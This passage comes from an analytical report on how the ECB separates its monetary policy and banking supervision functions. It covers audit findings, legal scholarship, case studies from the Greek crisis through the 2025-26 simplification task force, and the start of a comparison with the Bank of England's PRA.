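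The ECB accepted most of the Court's recommendations. These included examining the risks of shared services, setting up separate reporting lines where needed and considering a stronger role for the heads of supervision in the budget. Ministers also asked the ECB to report each year on how far shared services supported both functions.

### The Vice-Chair's double role

According to the Regulation's preamble, supervisory staff should report to the Chair of the Supervisory Board, who has no part in monetary policy. The auditors found that in practice they also reported to the Vice-Chair, who sits on the Executive Board and the Governing Council. The supervisory divisions of the legal and statistics departments reported on the supervisory side only to the Vice-Chair. The auditors feared that this could discourage lawyers from expressing views that would be unwelcome in one of the two functions.

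The Vice-Chair is involved at almost every point where the two functions meet. The Vice-Chair helps the Supervisory Board prepare a draft, presents it to the Governing Council, may object to it as a Council member, and chairs any mediation that follows. As a member of the Executive Board, the Vice-Chair also helps propose the supervisory budget and settle disputes over confidential data.

The argument for this arrangement is that, without the Vice-Chair, the leadership of supervision would have no vote on the Governing Council or the Executive Board. But a Vice-Chair who can explain a bank's weakness to rate-setters can also tell supervisors, while they are still drafting, what rate-setters would dislike.

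### An unused veto

The Commission's 2017 staff paper drew on interviews with the ECB, national supervisors and banks, and on confidential ECB documents. The staff did not ask to see decisions on individual banks and had no information about how members had voted, so they could not explain why the Governing Council had never objected to a draft.

When the Governing Council does not object to a draft, the reason may be that governors respect the supervisors' autonomy, or that supervisors wrote a draft they expected governors to accept. Suppose that the team supervising the property lender wants to raise its capital requirement by two percentage points. A central banker on the Supervisory Board warns that several governors fear a fall in lending, so the team settles for one point, and the Governing Council does not object. An outside observer could not distinguish this from a case in which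 the governors left the supervisors alone, even though the possibility of a veto halved the increase.

The Commission's figures suggest that disagreements arise before drafts reach the Governing Council. In 2015 the Supervisory Board ran about 800 written procedures and had to reconsider 40 of them because members objected. Many members come from central banks, so their objections may have reflected worries about monetary policy, but they could equally have concerned a bank's accounts or a point of national law.

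It is also possible that the governors did not read most drafts. The Administrative Board of Review, the outside experts whom banks can ask to review a decision, had completed 19 cases by December 2016. Thirteen led to new decisions, of which six were identical to the originals and seven differed, mostly by giving fuller reasons. The Governing Council had not objected to any of the 13 originals.

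An outsider would need the supervisors' early drafts, the Supervisory Board's minutes and any messages between supervisors and governors to find out which explanation is right. The ECB refused to give the auditors the minutes. The absence of objections is therefore compatible with real autonomy but cannot prove it.

The Commission was most doubtful about the Legal Service. Several national supervisors shared the auditors' concern that its lawyers could face conflicting duties, and one wanted a separate legal department even if it cost more. The main counterargument was that national central banks that supervise banks also use a single legal department. The Commission had no evidence of an actual conflict of interest there, but its staff had not seen files on individual banks. They called for an in-depth assessment of whether the separation inside the Legal Service was sufficient. By then,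 the ECB was assessing the risks of its shared services in general.

### The record since 2017

The European Commission is supposed to review the ECB's supervision every three years, but it postponed the second review because of the pandemic and other work. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) judges the ECB's response to the earlier findings "overall effective" and describes the supervisory system as mature. The report covers climate risk, cyber risk and money laundering at length. It does not discuss the separation from monetary policy, shared services or the Legal Service, although the Regulation lists separation among the subjects for review. The favourable verdict is therefore not a finding that the ECB had dealt with the doubts raised in 2017.

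Public documents show mixed progress on the auditors' main points.

| Problem in 2016 | Later position |
|---|---|
| Too many routine decisions | Managers have taken some decisions since 2017 |
| Auditors' access to documents | The ECB and the Court signed an agreement on exchanging information |
| No analysis of risks in shared services | The ECB was carrying one out in 2017; the Commission's 2023 review does not give the outcome |
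| Heads of supervision only consulted on the budget | Unchanged in 2025 |
| Vice-Chair active in both functions | Unchanged in 2025 |

The ECB now reports on separation each year, and its account for 2025 deals mainly with information sharing. Staff handled data that identified banks, as well as assessments, under a framework that the Executive Board had approved and reviews periodically. The ECB does not publish the number of requests or refusals, so readers cannot tell whether the need-to-know test ever stops an exchange.

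The 2025 account also discloses that the ECB activated the emergency provision in Article 8 of the 2014 Decision because of geopolitical tensions. This allowed the two functions to exchange information more freely for a limited time. The ECB did not say who had activated the provision, for how long, or what information had passed. These details would show whether the provision is a narrow exception or a convenient way around the ordinary rules.

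According to the ECB, separation at the level of decisions "did not raise concerns" in 2025, and nobody needed the mediation panel. The ECB also reported no objection by the Governing Council. The absence of mediation would not by itself rule out an objection, because only a national supervisor can start mediation. The annual account of separation does not cover shared services, but the chapter on spending shows that supervision still shared legal, audit, personnel and communication services with the rest of the ECB.

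### How strict the separation should be

Legal scholars disagree about what Article 25 requires, and also about whether the ECB separates its functions too little or too much.

Nika argues in *The ECB's Independence and the Principle of Separation* that the separation is incomplete. The same governors decide for both functions, and the Supervisory Board is subordinate to them. Nika argues that full separation would need two bodies of equal standing, which only a Treaty amendment could create. The Regulation's preamble acknowledges legal constraints on its design. Nika's main concern is that conflicts between the two tasks endanger the ECB's independence. This argument is about the ECB's structure, so the lack of a proven case of interference does not refute it.

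Goldmann's *United in Diversity?* (2018) reads the same rules more loosely. Article 25 says that supervision must be "without prejudice to" monetary policy and must not interfere with it. Goldmann takes these requirements to forbid harmful influence but not helpful influence. Supervision must also not be "determined by" monetary policy, which Goldmann takes to forbid only a dominant influence, and the word "separately" is read as referring to how the ECB organises its work. The common Governing Council and the Vice-Chair's double role support this interpretation, since lawmakers who wanted complete isolation would probably not have kept these links. However, one passage in the preamble supports a stricter reading, because it calls for supervision "unfettered by other, non-prudential considerations".

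If Goldmann is right, supervisors could give the property lender longer to raise capital because a sudden demand would make it cut lending just as the ECB was trying to stimulate the economy. The lender's safety would have to remain the main purpose, and the extra time would have to be proportionate. Rate-setters could likewise take account of weak banks, but only to keep prices stable. Goldmann bases this limit partly on the EU Court of Justice's 2015 *Gauweiler* judgment, which accepted that the ECB may act to ensure that its monetary policy reaches the economy.

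Goldmann also believes that strict separation could defeat its own purpose. If supervisors ignored monetary policy entirely, the Governing Council would face supervisory decisions that worked against its own interest rate policy, and it would probably reject them. That would put monetary policy first and leave taxpayers exposed to the cost of rescuing banks. The Governing Council is not known to have rejected any draft decision, which could mean that such conflicts are rare or that supervisors already take monetary policy into account.

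The looser reading is hard to enforce. Giving the property lender extra time could be sensible coordination or the forbearance that separation is meant to prevent, depending on how much weight the supervisors gave to monetary policy. Outsiders cannot see that weight because the file is confidential. A stricter rule would forbid some useful coordination but would be easier to check.

Alexander, in *The European Central Bank and Banking Supervision* (2016), goes further and argues that separation weakens both functions. Since the financial crisis, central banks have made long-term loans to commercial banks and bought securities from them to increase lending. To judge whether such measures will work, they need to know which banks are healthy enough to lend. Alexander held that the Regulation denied the ECB's monetary side this information and denied supervisors the data behind monetary policy.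 That overstates the barrier, because the 2014 Decision allows both kinds of exchange with the Executive Board's approval. The remaining objections are that approval takes time and that staff may not know what to ask for.

Angeloni shared the worry about isolation but thought the ECB had largely avoided it. Teams that work apart and are each rewarded for their own results can miss dangers they would see together, as many did before the financial crisis. Angeloni wanted staff to mix freely and thought the 2.5 kilometres between the ECB's headquarters and the supervisors' building was the greatest distance that would still allow daily contact.

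Angeloni considered conflicts of interest "overestimated". He argued that neither function could stray far from its purpose for long, because central banks have a legal duty to keep prices stable, the public can measure whether they do, and supervisors increasingly have clear goals and duties to explain themselves. This argument is more convincing for monetary policy than for supervision, since inflation figures appear every month while leniency towards a bank can stay hidden for years. Angeloni accepted that supervision is often less transparent.

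Nika, Alexander and Angeloni all discuss changing the Treaty, but they want different things from it. Nika wants to protect the ECB's independence. Alexander considers that independence too strong for a supervisor, because a supervisor's goals are harder to measure than inflation and its decisions restrict the rights of owners and creditors. Alexander therefore wants the ECB to answer more fully to parliaments and governments. Angeloni concedes that only a Treaty change could let supervisors make final decisions themselves, but warns that moving supervision out of the ECB could deprive supervisors of the protection from political pressure that the Treaty gives the central bank.

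## The ECB's two functions under pressure, 2015 to 2026

Four episodes are documented well enough in public to examine how the ECB's separation of monetary policy from banking supervision worked under pressure. The most useful evidence is a letter, a vote, a published rule or an action with only one plausible explanation. Decisions that coincide prove little, because a shock to the whole euro area can give supervisors and rate-setters separate reasons to do the same thing.

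### Greece, 2015

The first test came within three months of the ECB becoming a supervisor. In January 2015 Greek voters elected a government that wanted to renegotiate the country's rescue programme, and depositors began moving money out of Greek banks. On 4 February the Governing Council decided that banks could no longer pledge Greek government bonds as collateral for ordinary central bank loans. It said it could no longer assume that the programme's review would succeed. Greek banks came to depend on emergency loans from the Bank of Greece, the national central bank.

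The Bank of Greece made those loans at its own risk. The ECB's supervisors judged whether the borrowers were solvent, which was a condition of the loans. The Governing Council could restrict the loans under Article 14.4 of the ECB's statute if two thirds of the votes cast found that they interfered with the tasks of the euro area's central banks. Because governors take turns to vote, the Council had 21 votes at each meeting in 2015. If everyone voted, restricting the loans took 14 votes, so eight members could prevent it.

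The Council reviewed the ceiling on the loans almost every week and let it rise from about €60 billion in February to about €89 billion on 26 June. Hours later the Greek prime minister called a referendum on the creditors' terms, and talks on extending the programme collapsed.

| Date in 2015 | Political event | Governing Council's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June | Talks had collapsed the day before | Ceiling stays at the level of 26 June |
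| 6 July | Voters had rejected the creditors' terms the day before | Ceiling stays, and collateral counts for less |
| 16 July | Parliament had passed the first measures of a new deal the day before | Ceiling rises by €900 million |

Depositors were withdrawing cash so fast that Greek banks could not open while the ceiling on emergency lending was frozen. The government closed them from 29 June and limited withdrawals to €60 a day.

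Yanis Varoufakis, the Greek finance minister until July, accused the ECB of using the ceiling to force his government to accept the creditors' terms. The ECB had an interest in the outcome both as one of the three institutions negotiating with Greece and as an owner of Greek bonds, about €3.5 billion of which fell due on 20 July.

Mario Draghi, then the ECB's president, replied that the ECB followed rules and would lend as long as Greek banks were solvent and had enough collateral. The Council had let the loans grow by nearly half while the talks continued, and had then frozen them rather than withdrawing them. Jens Weidmann, the head of Germany's central bank, made the opposite complaint, that the loans risked financing the Greek government through its banks, which the Treaty forbids.

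The dates in the table fit both accounts. A central bank using its loans as leverage would freeze them when talks failed and relax the freeze after a concession. One applying a solvency rule would do the same, because Greek banks held government debt and much of their capital consisted of tax claims on the state. The banks were probably insolvent if the government defaulted and probably solvent if it reached a deal.

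Danièle Nouy, the first Chair of the Supervisory Board, said publicly that the banks were solvent. Had she said otherwise, the loans would have had to stop, and Greece might have had to leave the euro. Supervisors therefore had a strong reason to find the banks solvent, whatever the accounts showed. Their later examination provides a partial check on that verdict. In October 2015 they found that the four largest Greek banks needed €4.4 billion of new capital in the expected economic conditions and €14.4 billion in a severe downturn. These shortfalls were large, but a bank can lack required capital and still be solvent, so the findings are compatible with an honest verdict in June. By October, however, a new rescue programme had improved the prospects of the state on which the banks relied.

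In March 2015 the ECB also told the largest Greek banks not to add to their holdings of short-term government debt, according to news reports at the time. The order closed one of the government's last sources of cash. A supervisor would want banks to lend less to a nearly bankrupt borrower, and a central banker would want to keep emergency loans from ending up with the government. Either reason would have been sufficient, so the order does not show whether one function was serving the other.

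The ECB's use of leverage over Ireland is documented. In November 2010 Jean-Claude Trichet, Draghi's predecessor, wrote to the Irish finance minister that the Governing Council would authorise further emergency loans only if Ireland met several conditions, including a written commitment to request a rescue programme. The ECB released the letter four years later. No comparable letter to Greece is public. The Irish case makes the Greek charge more plausible, but the ECB did not yet supervise banks in 2010, so the case shows how it used loans and not any misuse of supervision.

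Outsiders could follow the ceiling through announcements and leaks, but they could not see how governors voted, what the supervisors wrote about solvency, or what legal advice the Council had on its power to restrict the loans. Varoufakis and Fabio De Masi, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the ECB to release an outside lawyer's opinion of 23 April 2015 on Article 14.4. The ECB refused, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the refusal in December 2020. The European Court of Auditors also gave up trying to assess the ECB's part in the Greek programmes because the ECB had not given it enough evidence.

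On the date of that legal opinion, Angeloni (2015), in *Rethinking banking supervision and the SSM perspective*, told an audience that the separation arrangements "are working". He argued, without mentioning Greece, that the two bodies' clear legal mandates made it unlikely that their responsibilities would blur. In Greece the mandates were clear enough, but the Governing Council's decision rested on the supervisors' judgement, which in turn depended on what the Governing Council and the other creditors would do next.

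### The pandemic, 2020

On 12 March 2020, as the pandemic was shutting down the Italian economy, the ECB announced measures under both functions to keep credit flowing. The Governing Council offered cheaper long-term loans to banks that kept lending to firms and households, and enlarged its bond purchases. The supervisors let banks run down capital they normally had to hold above the legal minimum.

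Eight days later the supervisors put the capital relief at €120 billion and estimated that it could absorb losses or finance up to €1.8 trillion of loans. The lending estimate is based on just under seven cents of capital for each euro of new loans. On 27 March they asked banks to pay no dividends and buy back no shares, which kept about €30 billion in the banks. On 30 April the Governing Council again eased the terms of its own loans to banks, cutting the lowest rate to minus 1%, which meant a bank could earn 1% a year by borrowing. Banks took out €1.3 trillion of these loans in June.

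The supervisors wanted banks to survive heavy losses without all cutting their lending at once, since a bank that refuses credit to sound customers can turn them into bad debtors. The Governing Council wanted its low rates to reach borrowers. These aims overlapped, but the Supervisory Board drafted the capital and dividend measures, the Governing Council decided the terms of its loans to banks, and national authorities released most of the extra buffers they controlled.

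A chart in *Consultation on the competitiveness of the EU banking sector* (Buch, 2026) shows that lower requirements made up little of the relief. Claudia Buch has chaired the Supervisory Board since 2024. Her figures cover only the highest-quality capital and are percentages of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. The last column also includes the legal minimum and other buffers.

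| Year | Requirement set for each bank | Guidance set for each bank | Countercyclical buffer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 11.2 |
| 2020 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| 2021 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10.1 |
| 2022 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 10.4 |
| 2023 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 10.8 |
| 2024 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 11.2 |

The guidance, a cushion that supervisors expect above the binding requirements, barely changed because supervisors let banks fall below it instead of reducing it. The binding requirement for each bank fell by 0.7 points, mostly because the ECB let banks meet part of it with lower-quality capital. Lawmakers had scheduled that change for January 2021, and the ECB brought it forward. The countercyclical buffer, which national authorities raise in good times and release in bad ones, fell to zero and later rose well above its earlier level.

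The announcements of 12 March 2020 suggest that the two functions were coordinating, since departments with no contact would hardly have chosen the same day. The emergency information rule also exists for such moments. But a common shock explains much of the similarity, and a supervisor could reach the same conclusions from outside the central bank. Sweden's bank supervisor, a separate agency from its central bank, cut its countercyclical buffer from 2.5% to zero on 16 March. It also urged banks not to pay dividends.

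The ECB's two functions are documented as coordinating in September 2020 over the leverage ratio, which measures a bank's capital as a share of all its assets, however safe they are. When a central bank buys bonds and lends freely, commercial banks end up with large deposits at the central bank, so their assets grow and the ratio falls. To make monetary policy easier to carry out, an EU law of June 2020 allowed supervisors to exclude those deposits from the calculation in exceptional circumstances, after consulting the central bank. The Governing Council confirmed that the circumstances were exceptional, and the supervisors granted the exemption on 17 September. It raised the average ratio of 5.36% by about 0.3 percentage points.

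Here a supervisory rule gave way to monetary policy. Lawmakers had authorised this, the ECB published it, and it reduced safety only slightly because a deposit at the central bank is almost risk-free. It shows that the two functions can work together in public when the law specifies when they may do so.

The evidence that supervision was subordinated to monetary policy is weaker. To establish this, an outsider would need a case in which supervisors accepted a real danger to banks for the sake of monetary policy. The closest case is their leniency towards borrowers who had stopped paying, which could have hidden losses while keeping credit flowing. But in December 2020 the supervisors wrote to banks' chief executives demanding that they identify customers unlikely to repay. They also kept some restriction on dividends until September 2021, against shareholders' wishes.

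Preserving capital may also have helped lending. Elderson (2026), in *Fireside chat*, cited research by Germany's central bank on the pandemic and the energy shock that followed. German banks with capital above 14% of risk-weighted assets increased their lending by up to 3.6%, compared with 2.6% for banks below 12%. The difference fits the supervisors' view that keeping dividends in the banks served both functions, but it does not prove that capital caused the extra lending, because stronger banks may have had healthier customers.

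Coordination is therefore documented for the leverage ratio and likely for the timing in March. No public evidence shows that the supervisors would have chosen differently if they had not had a monetary policy to support.

### The rate rises of 2022 and 2023

During the pandemic, continued bank lending served both functions. The later surge in inflation brought them closer to the conflict in the invented case of the bank with €100 billion of old loans. The ECB raised its rates by 4.5 percentage points between July 2022 and September 2023, the sharpest tightening in its history, according to the ECB's *Annual Report 2025*. The rate it pays on banks' deposits rose from minus 0.5% to 4%.

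Rate-setters wanted credit to become more expensive so that people would spend less, while supervisors wanted to know which banks would lose money as old loans and bonds fell in value. In December 2021, seven months before the first rate rise, the supervisors had already named sudden changes in interest rates as a danger in their published priorities. During 2022 they reviewed how roughly thirty banks measured and managed that risk, and inspectors followed up at individual banks.

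In July 2023 the supervisors also reported that rising interest rates had left banks with unrealised losses of €73 billion on bonds they planned to hold to maturity, after allowing for hedges (contracts that pay out when rates rise). That was well under a tenth of the banks' capital, but the losses would have grown by a further €155 billion in a severe scenario. A supervisor protecting the rate-setters from awkward questions would have had little reason to publish either figure while rates were still rising.

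Total capital requirements also rose, from 10.4% in 2022 to 11.2% in 2024 in Buch's chart, mainly because national authorities raised the countercyclical buffer. Banks therefore faced tighter monetary policy and higher buffers at the same time. This is the opposite of the leniency that critics fear from central banks that also supervise, although it was largely the work of national authorities, not the ECB's own supervisors.

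The harder question is whether concern for banks slowed the rate rises. The sequence of the ten increases, in percentage points, was as follows.

| Period | Increases |
|---|---|
| July to October 2022 | 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 |
| December 2022 to March 2023 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| May to September 2023 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

The best test of the separation came on 16 March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank in California had failed six days earlier after losses on its bonds, and shares in the Swiss bank Credit Suisse had collapsed the day before. The Governing Council still raised interest rates by half a percentage point, as it had signalled. The published account of the meeting records that a very large majority supported the rise. Some members would have preferred to wait until tensions in financial markets had subsided, so concern about banks was part of the discussion but did not change the decision.

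At its next meeting, in May, the ECB raised rates by only a quarter of a percentage point. The turmoil may have contributed, but the ECB had already slowed its increases once in December, before the turmoil began. By May its surveys also showed banks tightening their lending terms, an intended effect of higher rates that reduced the need for further increases.

The Governing Council was also willing to make monetary policy decisions that reduced bank earnings. In October 2022 it worsened the terms of the cheap loans it had made during the pandemic, from which banks could have profited easily as rates rose. In July 2023 it decided to stop paying interest on the deposits that banks must keep with it. This cost banks around €6 billion a year, based on about €165 billion of deposits and a rate of 3.75%.

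But the banks were in far less danger than the one in the invented case, which paid depositors the full central bank rate. Real banks were slow to raise the rates they paid on ordinary household accounts, while many of their loans had variable rates or matured quickly. Their profits rose, and Elderson put their return on equity, the yearly profit as a share of the owners' stake, at about 10%. The episode shows that the Governing Council could tighten policy sharply when banks were profitable and faced a short scare from abroad. It is weaker evidence about what the Council would do if higher rates threatened a large euro area bank.

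Outsiders could verify much more about the monetary decisions than about what supervisors contributed to them. The account of each meeting gives the arguments without naming the speakers. Supervisors presumably had a great deal to tell governors about individual banks in March 2023, but the account does not reproduce what they said.

### The simplification task force, 2025 and 2026

The most recent pressure came from concerns about competitiveness rather than from inflation or a crisis. European politicians had begun to worry that their economies were falling behind, and banks had long complained that heavy regulation put them at a disadvantage to American rivals.

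Early in 2025 the central bank governors of Germany, France, Italy and Spain wrote to the European Commission asking for a "comprehensive assessment" of banking rules and a level playing field with other major jurisdictions. Free Malaysia Today's *ECB launches new task force to simplify banking regulation* (2025), a Bloomberg report, said this unsettled colleagues on the Governing Council, who disliked the precedent of a few governors asking the Commission to intervene in a core responsibility of the ECB. One official feared that politicians who wanted to deregulate banks would hijack the governors' effort.

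In March 2025 the Governing Council created the High-Level Task Force on Simplification. The ECB lists seven members: Luis de Guindos, then the ECB's Vice-President, who chaired it; the governors of the central banks of Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and Italy; and Sharon Donnery, one of the ECB's representatives on the Supervisory Board. Six of the seven sat on the Governing Council, which sets interest rates, and three of those six led central banks whose governors had signed the letter. Neither the Chair nor the Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board was a member.

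Two people who spoke to Bloomberg expected tension with the supervisors, who regarded bank regulation as their territory. The commentator ecbwatch, in *It's Complicated*, thought the ECB's leadership was trying to take the regulatory debate away from them. In this account, the supervisors firmly opposed looser rules, while Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, had taken a more growth-friendly line. The task force also reported to de Guindos, so officials from the financial stability department would probably do the drafting, and the Governing Council, to which Buch does not belong, would approve the result.

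The membership and the sign-off are documented, but the motive is inferred. ecbwatch suggested that the task force may instead have served to manage disagreements inside the ECB or to bring the governors who wrote the letter back into line. A joint task force would have stopped four governors from lobbying on their own, which may have appealed even to colleagues who did not share their views.

#### What the supervisors contributed

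In a speech in April 2025, soon after the task force was formed, Donnery proposed three tests for any change: it should truly simplify the rules, leave banks as resilient as before, and bring European markets closer together. She called resilience a "red line". In September, The Irish Times' *ECB’s Donnery says banking resilience must not be lost in simplification push* (2025) reported the same warning. By then, Buch had given investors a speech titled *Simplification without deregulation* (2025).

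The ECB published the task force's recommendations on 11 December 2025 in *Simplification of the European prudential regulatory, supervisory and reporting framework* (2025). Two of the four guiding principles, keeping the current level of resilience and fostering integration, matched two of Donnery's three tests. The other two principles were effective supervision and compliance with international standards. The overlap suggests that the supervisors shaped the recommendations, though most governors could have accepted these principles without being persuaded.

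The supervisors also had a formal channel. According to the ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience*, which the supervisors released the same day, the task force consulted the Supervisory Board on supervisory matters. The ECB did not publish the Board's advice, so outsiders cannot compare it with the final text.

The supervisors' own reforms also predated the task force. In 2022 they commissioned outside experts to review their yearly assessments of banks, and in 2024 they decided on changes. The number of new demands they made in those assessments, such as improving internal controls, fell from about 700 in 2021 to fewer than 400 in 2025. They attribute the fall to a sharper focus on serious problems and to acting on others earlier in the year, though a critic might call it a softening. Either way, the task force cannot have started it, because most of the groundwork came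 before the governors' letter.

#### Where competitiveness entered

The task force's stated aim was to find complexity that might "unnecessarily hamper the competitiveness of euro area banks" and burden them so heavily that they served the economy less well. This is documented evidence that competitiveness arguments entered the ECB's position on supervision through a group that rate-setters dominated. The Governing Council endorsed all 17 recommendations.

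Most of the task force's recommendations concern law and reporting. Two directly concern supervisors' daily work. They would make supervisory powers more uniform across countries and reduce the number of fixed procedures, such as the legal duty to review banks' internal risk models every three years. The task force also wanted to merge or adjust the extra leverage ratio requirements that supervisors can impose on a bank.

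Recommendation 8 matters most for separation. It would make the Governing Council responsible for a "holistic view" of the total capital that euro area banks must hold. The task force pointed out that no authority has that job, because legislators, supervisors and national authorities each set part of the total. The Governing Council would work through the Macroprudential Forum, where it already meets the Supervisory Board, and would not interfere in decisions on individual banks. The task force promised full respect for the separation principle.

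Whether that promise would hold depends on what happens after the Council reaches a view. In Buch's chart, the total for 2026 was 11.2% of risk-weighted assets. The law fixes 7 points of that, a minimum of 4.5 plus a standard buffer of 2.5. National authorities largely control about 2 points, and supervisors set the remaining 2.3 bank by bank. If the Governing Council found the total too high and lawmakers did nothing, supervisors would control more than half of the adjustable part. The Council could make its wishes clear to them without mentioning any single bank. The task force left open what mechanism would put the Council's findings into effect.

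A holistic view could also show that banks hold too little capital, or that national buffers overlap with supervisors' demands for the same risk, so the proposal is not a disguised cut in capital requirements. But it would give the body that sets interest rates its first formal, regular occasion to comment on the overall result of supervision.

Article 25 offers little protection here because its bans concern monetary policy, not competitiveness. The governors on the task force were speaking for banking systems whose weakness they saw as a national or European problem, rather than trying to make an interest rate more effective. The article's rule on objectives applies only when the ECB supervises. Advising lawmakers is probably not supervision in that sense, so the task force could propose changes to the supervisors' powers without breaching the rule.

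#### The follow-up in 2026

In April 2026 the Governing Council answered a Commission consultation on bank competitiveness. The answer, which all euro area central banks endorsed, built on the task force's work, according to A&O Shearman's *Eurosystem's response to EC consultation* (2026). Retail Banker International reported that the Council repeated its request for responsibility for the holistic view.

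De Guindos and Buch both commented when the ECB released the answer. Cyprus Mail's *Banking union progress key to competitiveness, ECB says* (2026) quotes Buch on the benefits of larger, better-integrated markets. When she presented the answer on 6 May, she defined competitiveness in her slides as a quality of individual banks, not of a banking system, and warned against measuring it by profits or share prices. She also called resilience a prerequisite for growth in the slides.

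By then the supervisors had adopted the language of competitiveness while trying to control its meaning. In his speech *Resilient banks through effective supervision* the previous November, Elderson (2025) had presented supervision as a pillar of Europe's competitiveness. Supervisors may sincerely believe this, and there is evidence for it. The argument is also obviously useful to officials who want to keep their standards while politicians ask what they are doing for growth.

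The European Commission published its conclusions on 17 July 2026 in *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026). Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy, had said in December 2025 that the Commission would take the ECB's recommendations into account, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones presentation of proposals for simplifying banking prudential rules* (2025). In *The European Commission's Report on Banking Competitiveness* (2026), the lawyers Huertas and Schmidt expect draft legislation in the first quarter of 2027.

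The task force had proposed merging or adjusting the supervisors' leverage requirements, but the Commission undertook to remove them. Huertas and Schmidt note that the Commission's own consultation had only raised removal for consideration. The task force may have made removal easier by calling the requirements needless complexity, but banks and governments were also lobbying. Six governments, including those of Germany, France and Italy, sent the Commission proposals at about the same time.

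The European Commission was more cautious about coordination. Its *Questions and answers on the Report* includes a commitment to encourage authorities to coordinate better when they set requirements, which is much less than giving the Governing Council a new responsibility. Huertas and Schmidt read the Commission as placing competitiveness beside financial stability as an equal objective, whereas the Commission described stability as a precondition for competitiveness. If lawmakers wrote equal objectives into the supervisors' mandate, they would change supervision far more than any message from the monetary side could.

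In September Elderson, the Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board, showed little enthusiasm for the holistic view, which the Governing Council had endorsed nine months earlier. He said it "may merit some consideration going forward" but must not get in the way of covering the risks of each individual bank. He also saw no evidence that capital requirements had held back lending, and warned that banks might use lower requirements to pay their shareholders more.

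Elderson reported quicker procedures instead. Decisions on banks' capital, such as permission to buy back shares, used to take several months but took less than six days on average in the second quarter of 2026. The time needed to approve simple securitisations, in which a bank packages loans and sells the risk, fell from three months to about seven days. Inspections at banks were about 10% shorter. The supervisors had also cut the data banks report for stress tests by about 55% and withdrawn around 40 of more than a hundred guidance documents.

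These changes make supervision cheaper for banks, and supervisors had planned many of them before the task force was set up. It is difficult to tell from processing times whether the speed has reduced rigour. Total capital requirements fell slightly, from 11.3% in 2025 to 11.2% in 2026, but within that total the binding requirement that supervisors set for each bank rose by 0.1 percentage points. No published decision on a bank shows a supervisor asking for less capital because governors wanted more competitive banks.

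## The Prudential Regulation Authority inside the Bank of England

The Bank of England supervised banks until 1998, when the United Kingdom moved supervision to a separate agency. Supervision returned to the Bank in 2013, first under a subsidiary and, since 2017, under one of the Bank's committees. Unlike the EU's lawmakers, Parliament had no treaty to work around, so each change reflects what ministers thought was wrong with the previous arrangement.

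### Why supervision left the Bank

In May 1997 a new government let the Bank of England set interest rates and, two weeks later, announced that the Bank would lose its role in banking supervision. The *Bank of England Act 1998* provided for the transfer, and the Financial Services Authority (FSA) took over that June.

Gordon Brown, then finance minister, argued that banks, insurers and securities firms increasingly did the same business and needed a single regulator. The Bank's record had also weakened its claim to the job. An official inquiry had criticised it for acting too slowly against BCCI, a fraudulent bank that regulators closed in 1991, and in 1995 Barings collapsed after one trader in Singapore lost £827 million. A central bank that set interest rates independently and also supervised the banks would have held a lot of unelected power. The fear that supervision would distort its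 decisions on interest rates seems to have mattered less.

Under the new system, the FSA supervised individual firms, the Bank watched over the financial system as a whole, and the Treasury was responsible for the law and for public money. A short memorandum set out how they should work together.

### What Northern Rock showed

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that raised most of its money from investors. By summer 2007, ordinary savers supplied less than a quarter of its funding. In August the investors stopped lending, and within days Northern Rock warned the FSA that it was in trouble. The FSA supervised the bank and judged it solvent, but only the Bank of England could lend on the scale required, and the Treasury would be responsible for any losses.

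The three authorities spent a month looking for a solution. Lloyds TSB considered buying Northern Rock but wanted a loan of up to £30 billion, which the authorities would not provide. On the evening of 13 September, before the authorities had announced anything, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for emergency support. Deposit insurance covered the first £2,000 in full and only 90% of the next £33,000, so savers had good reason to queue to withdraw their money. The queues ended after the Chancellor guaranteed their deposits on 17 September. The government nationalised the bank five months later.

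Poor supervision contributed as much as poor coordination, though the episode became the standard British argument against separate agencies. The FSA had planned its full reviews of Northern Rock three years apart. In June 2007 it let the bank use a new method of calculating its risks, which reduced the capital Northern Rock needed, and the bank promptly announced a higher dividend. The Bank of England had warned that April about banks' growing reliance on market funding, but it did not supervise banks, and the FSA did not make Northern Rock change how it funded itself. Mervyn King, the Governor, was also reluctant to lend because he feared rewarding careless banks, and a merged institution would still have had to decide whether to lend despite that risk.

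British politicians were still arguing about the cause eight years later, in a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2015). Lord Carrington blamed the separation between the Bank and the FSA, under which they did not pass on what they knew. Baroness Kramer replied that the Bank had failed too. She found it extraordinary to suggest that the Bank had seen the danger and kept quiet because it was someone else's job. If she was right, moving supervisors into the Bank would not be enough to make it act on what it knew.

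### A subsidiary with its own board

HM Treasury's *Post Legislative Scrutiny* (2021) describes problems beyond coordination: the FSA had too many responsibilities to concentrate on whether firms were sound, and the Bank lacked adequate tools to keep the system stable. Nobody was responsible for monitoring how one firm's weakness could endanger the rest.

The Financial Services Act 2012, which took effect on 1 April 2013, abolished the Financial Services Authority (FSA) and divided its work. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) became the supervisor of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a separate agency, took on oversight of how firms treat customers and of conduct in markets. The Act also created the Financial Policy Committee at the Bank to deal with risks to the whole system.

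As a subsidiary company of the Bank of England, the PRA was close to the Bank's information and money, but its board had its own legal duties. The PRA's chief executive was also a deputy governor of the Bank, and the Governor chaired the board. Outsiders had to form a majority of the board, and in 2015 they outnumbered insiders six to five.

One of the six was the chief executive of the FCA. Lord Sharkey objected that this person was not independent, because the Chancellor had recently forced out the previous chief executive, Martin Wheatley. The minister insisted that the FCA was entirely separate from the Bank. If Sharkey was right, the board had five insiders, five independent outsiders, and an FCA chief executive who needed the government's support to keep the job.

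### The argument over ending the subsidiary

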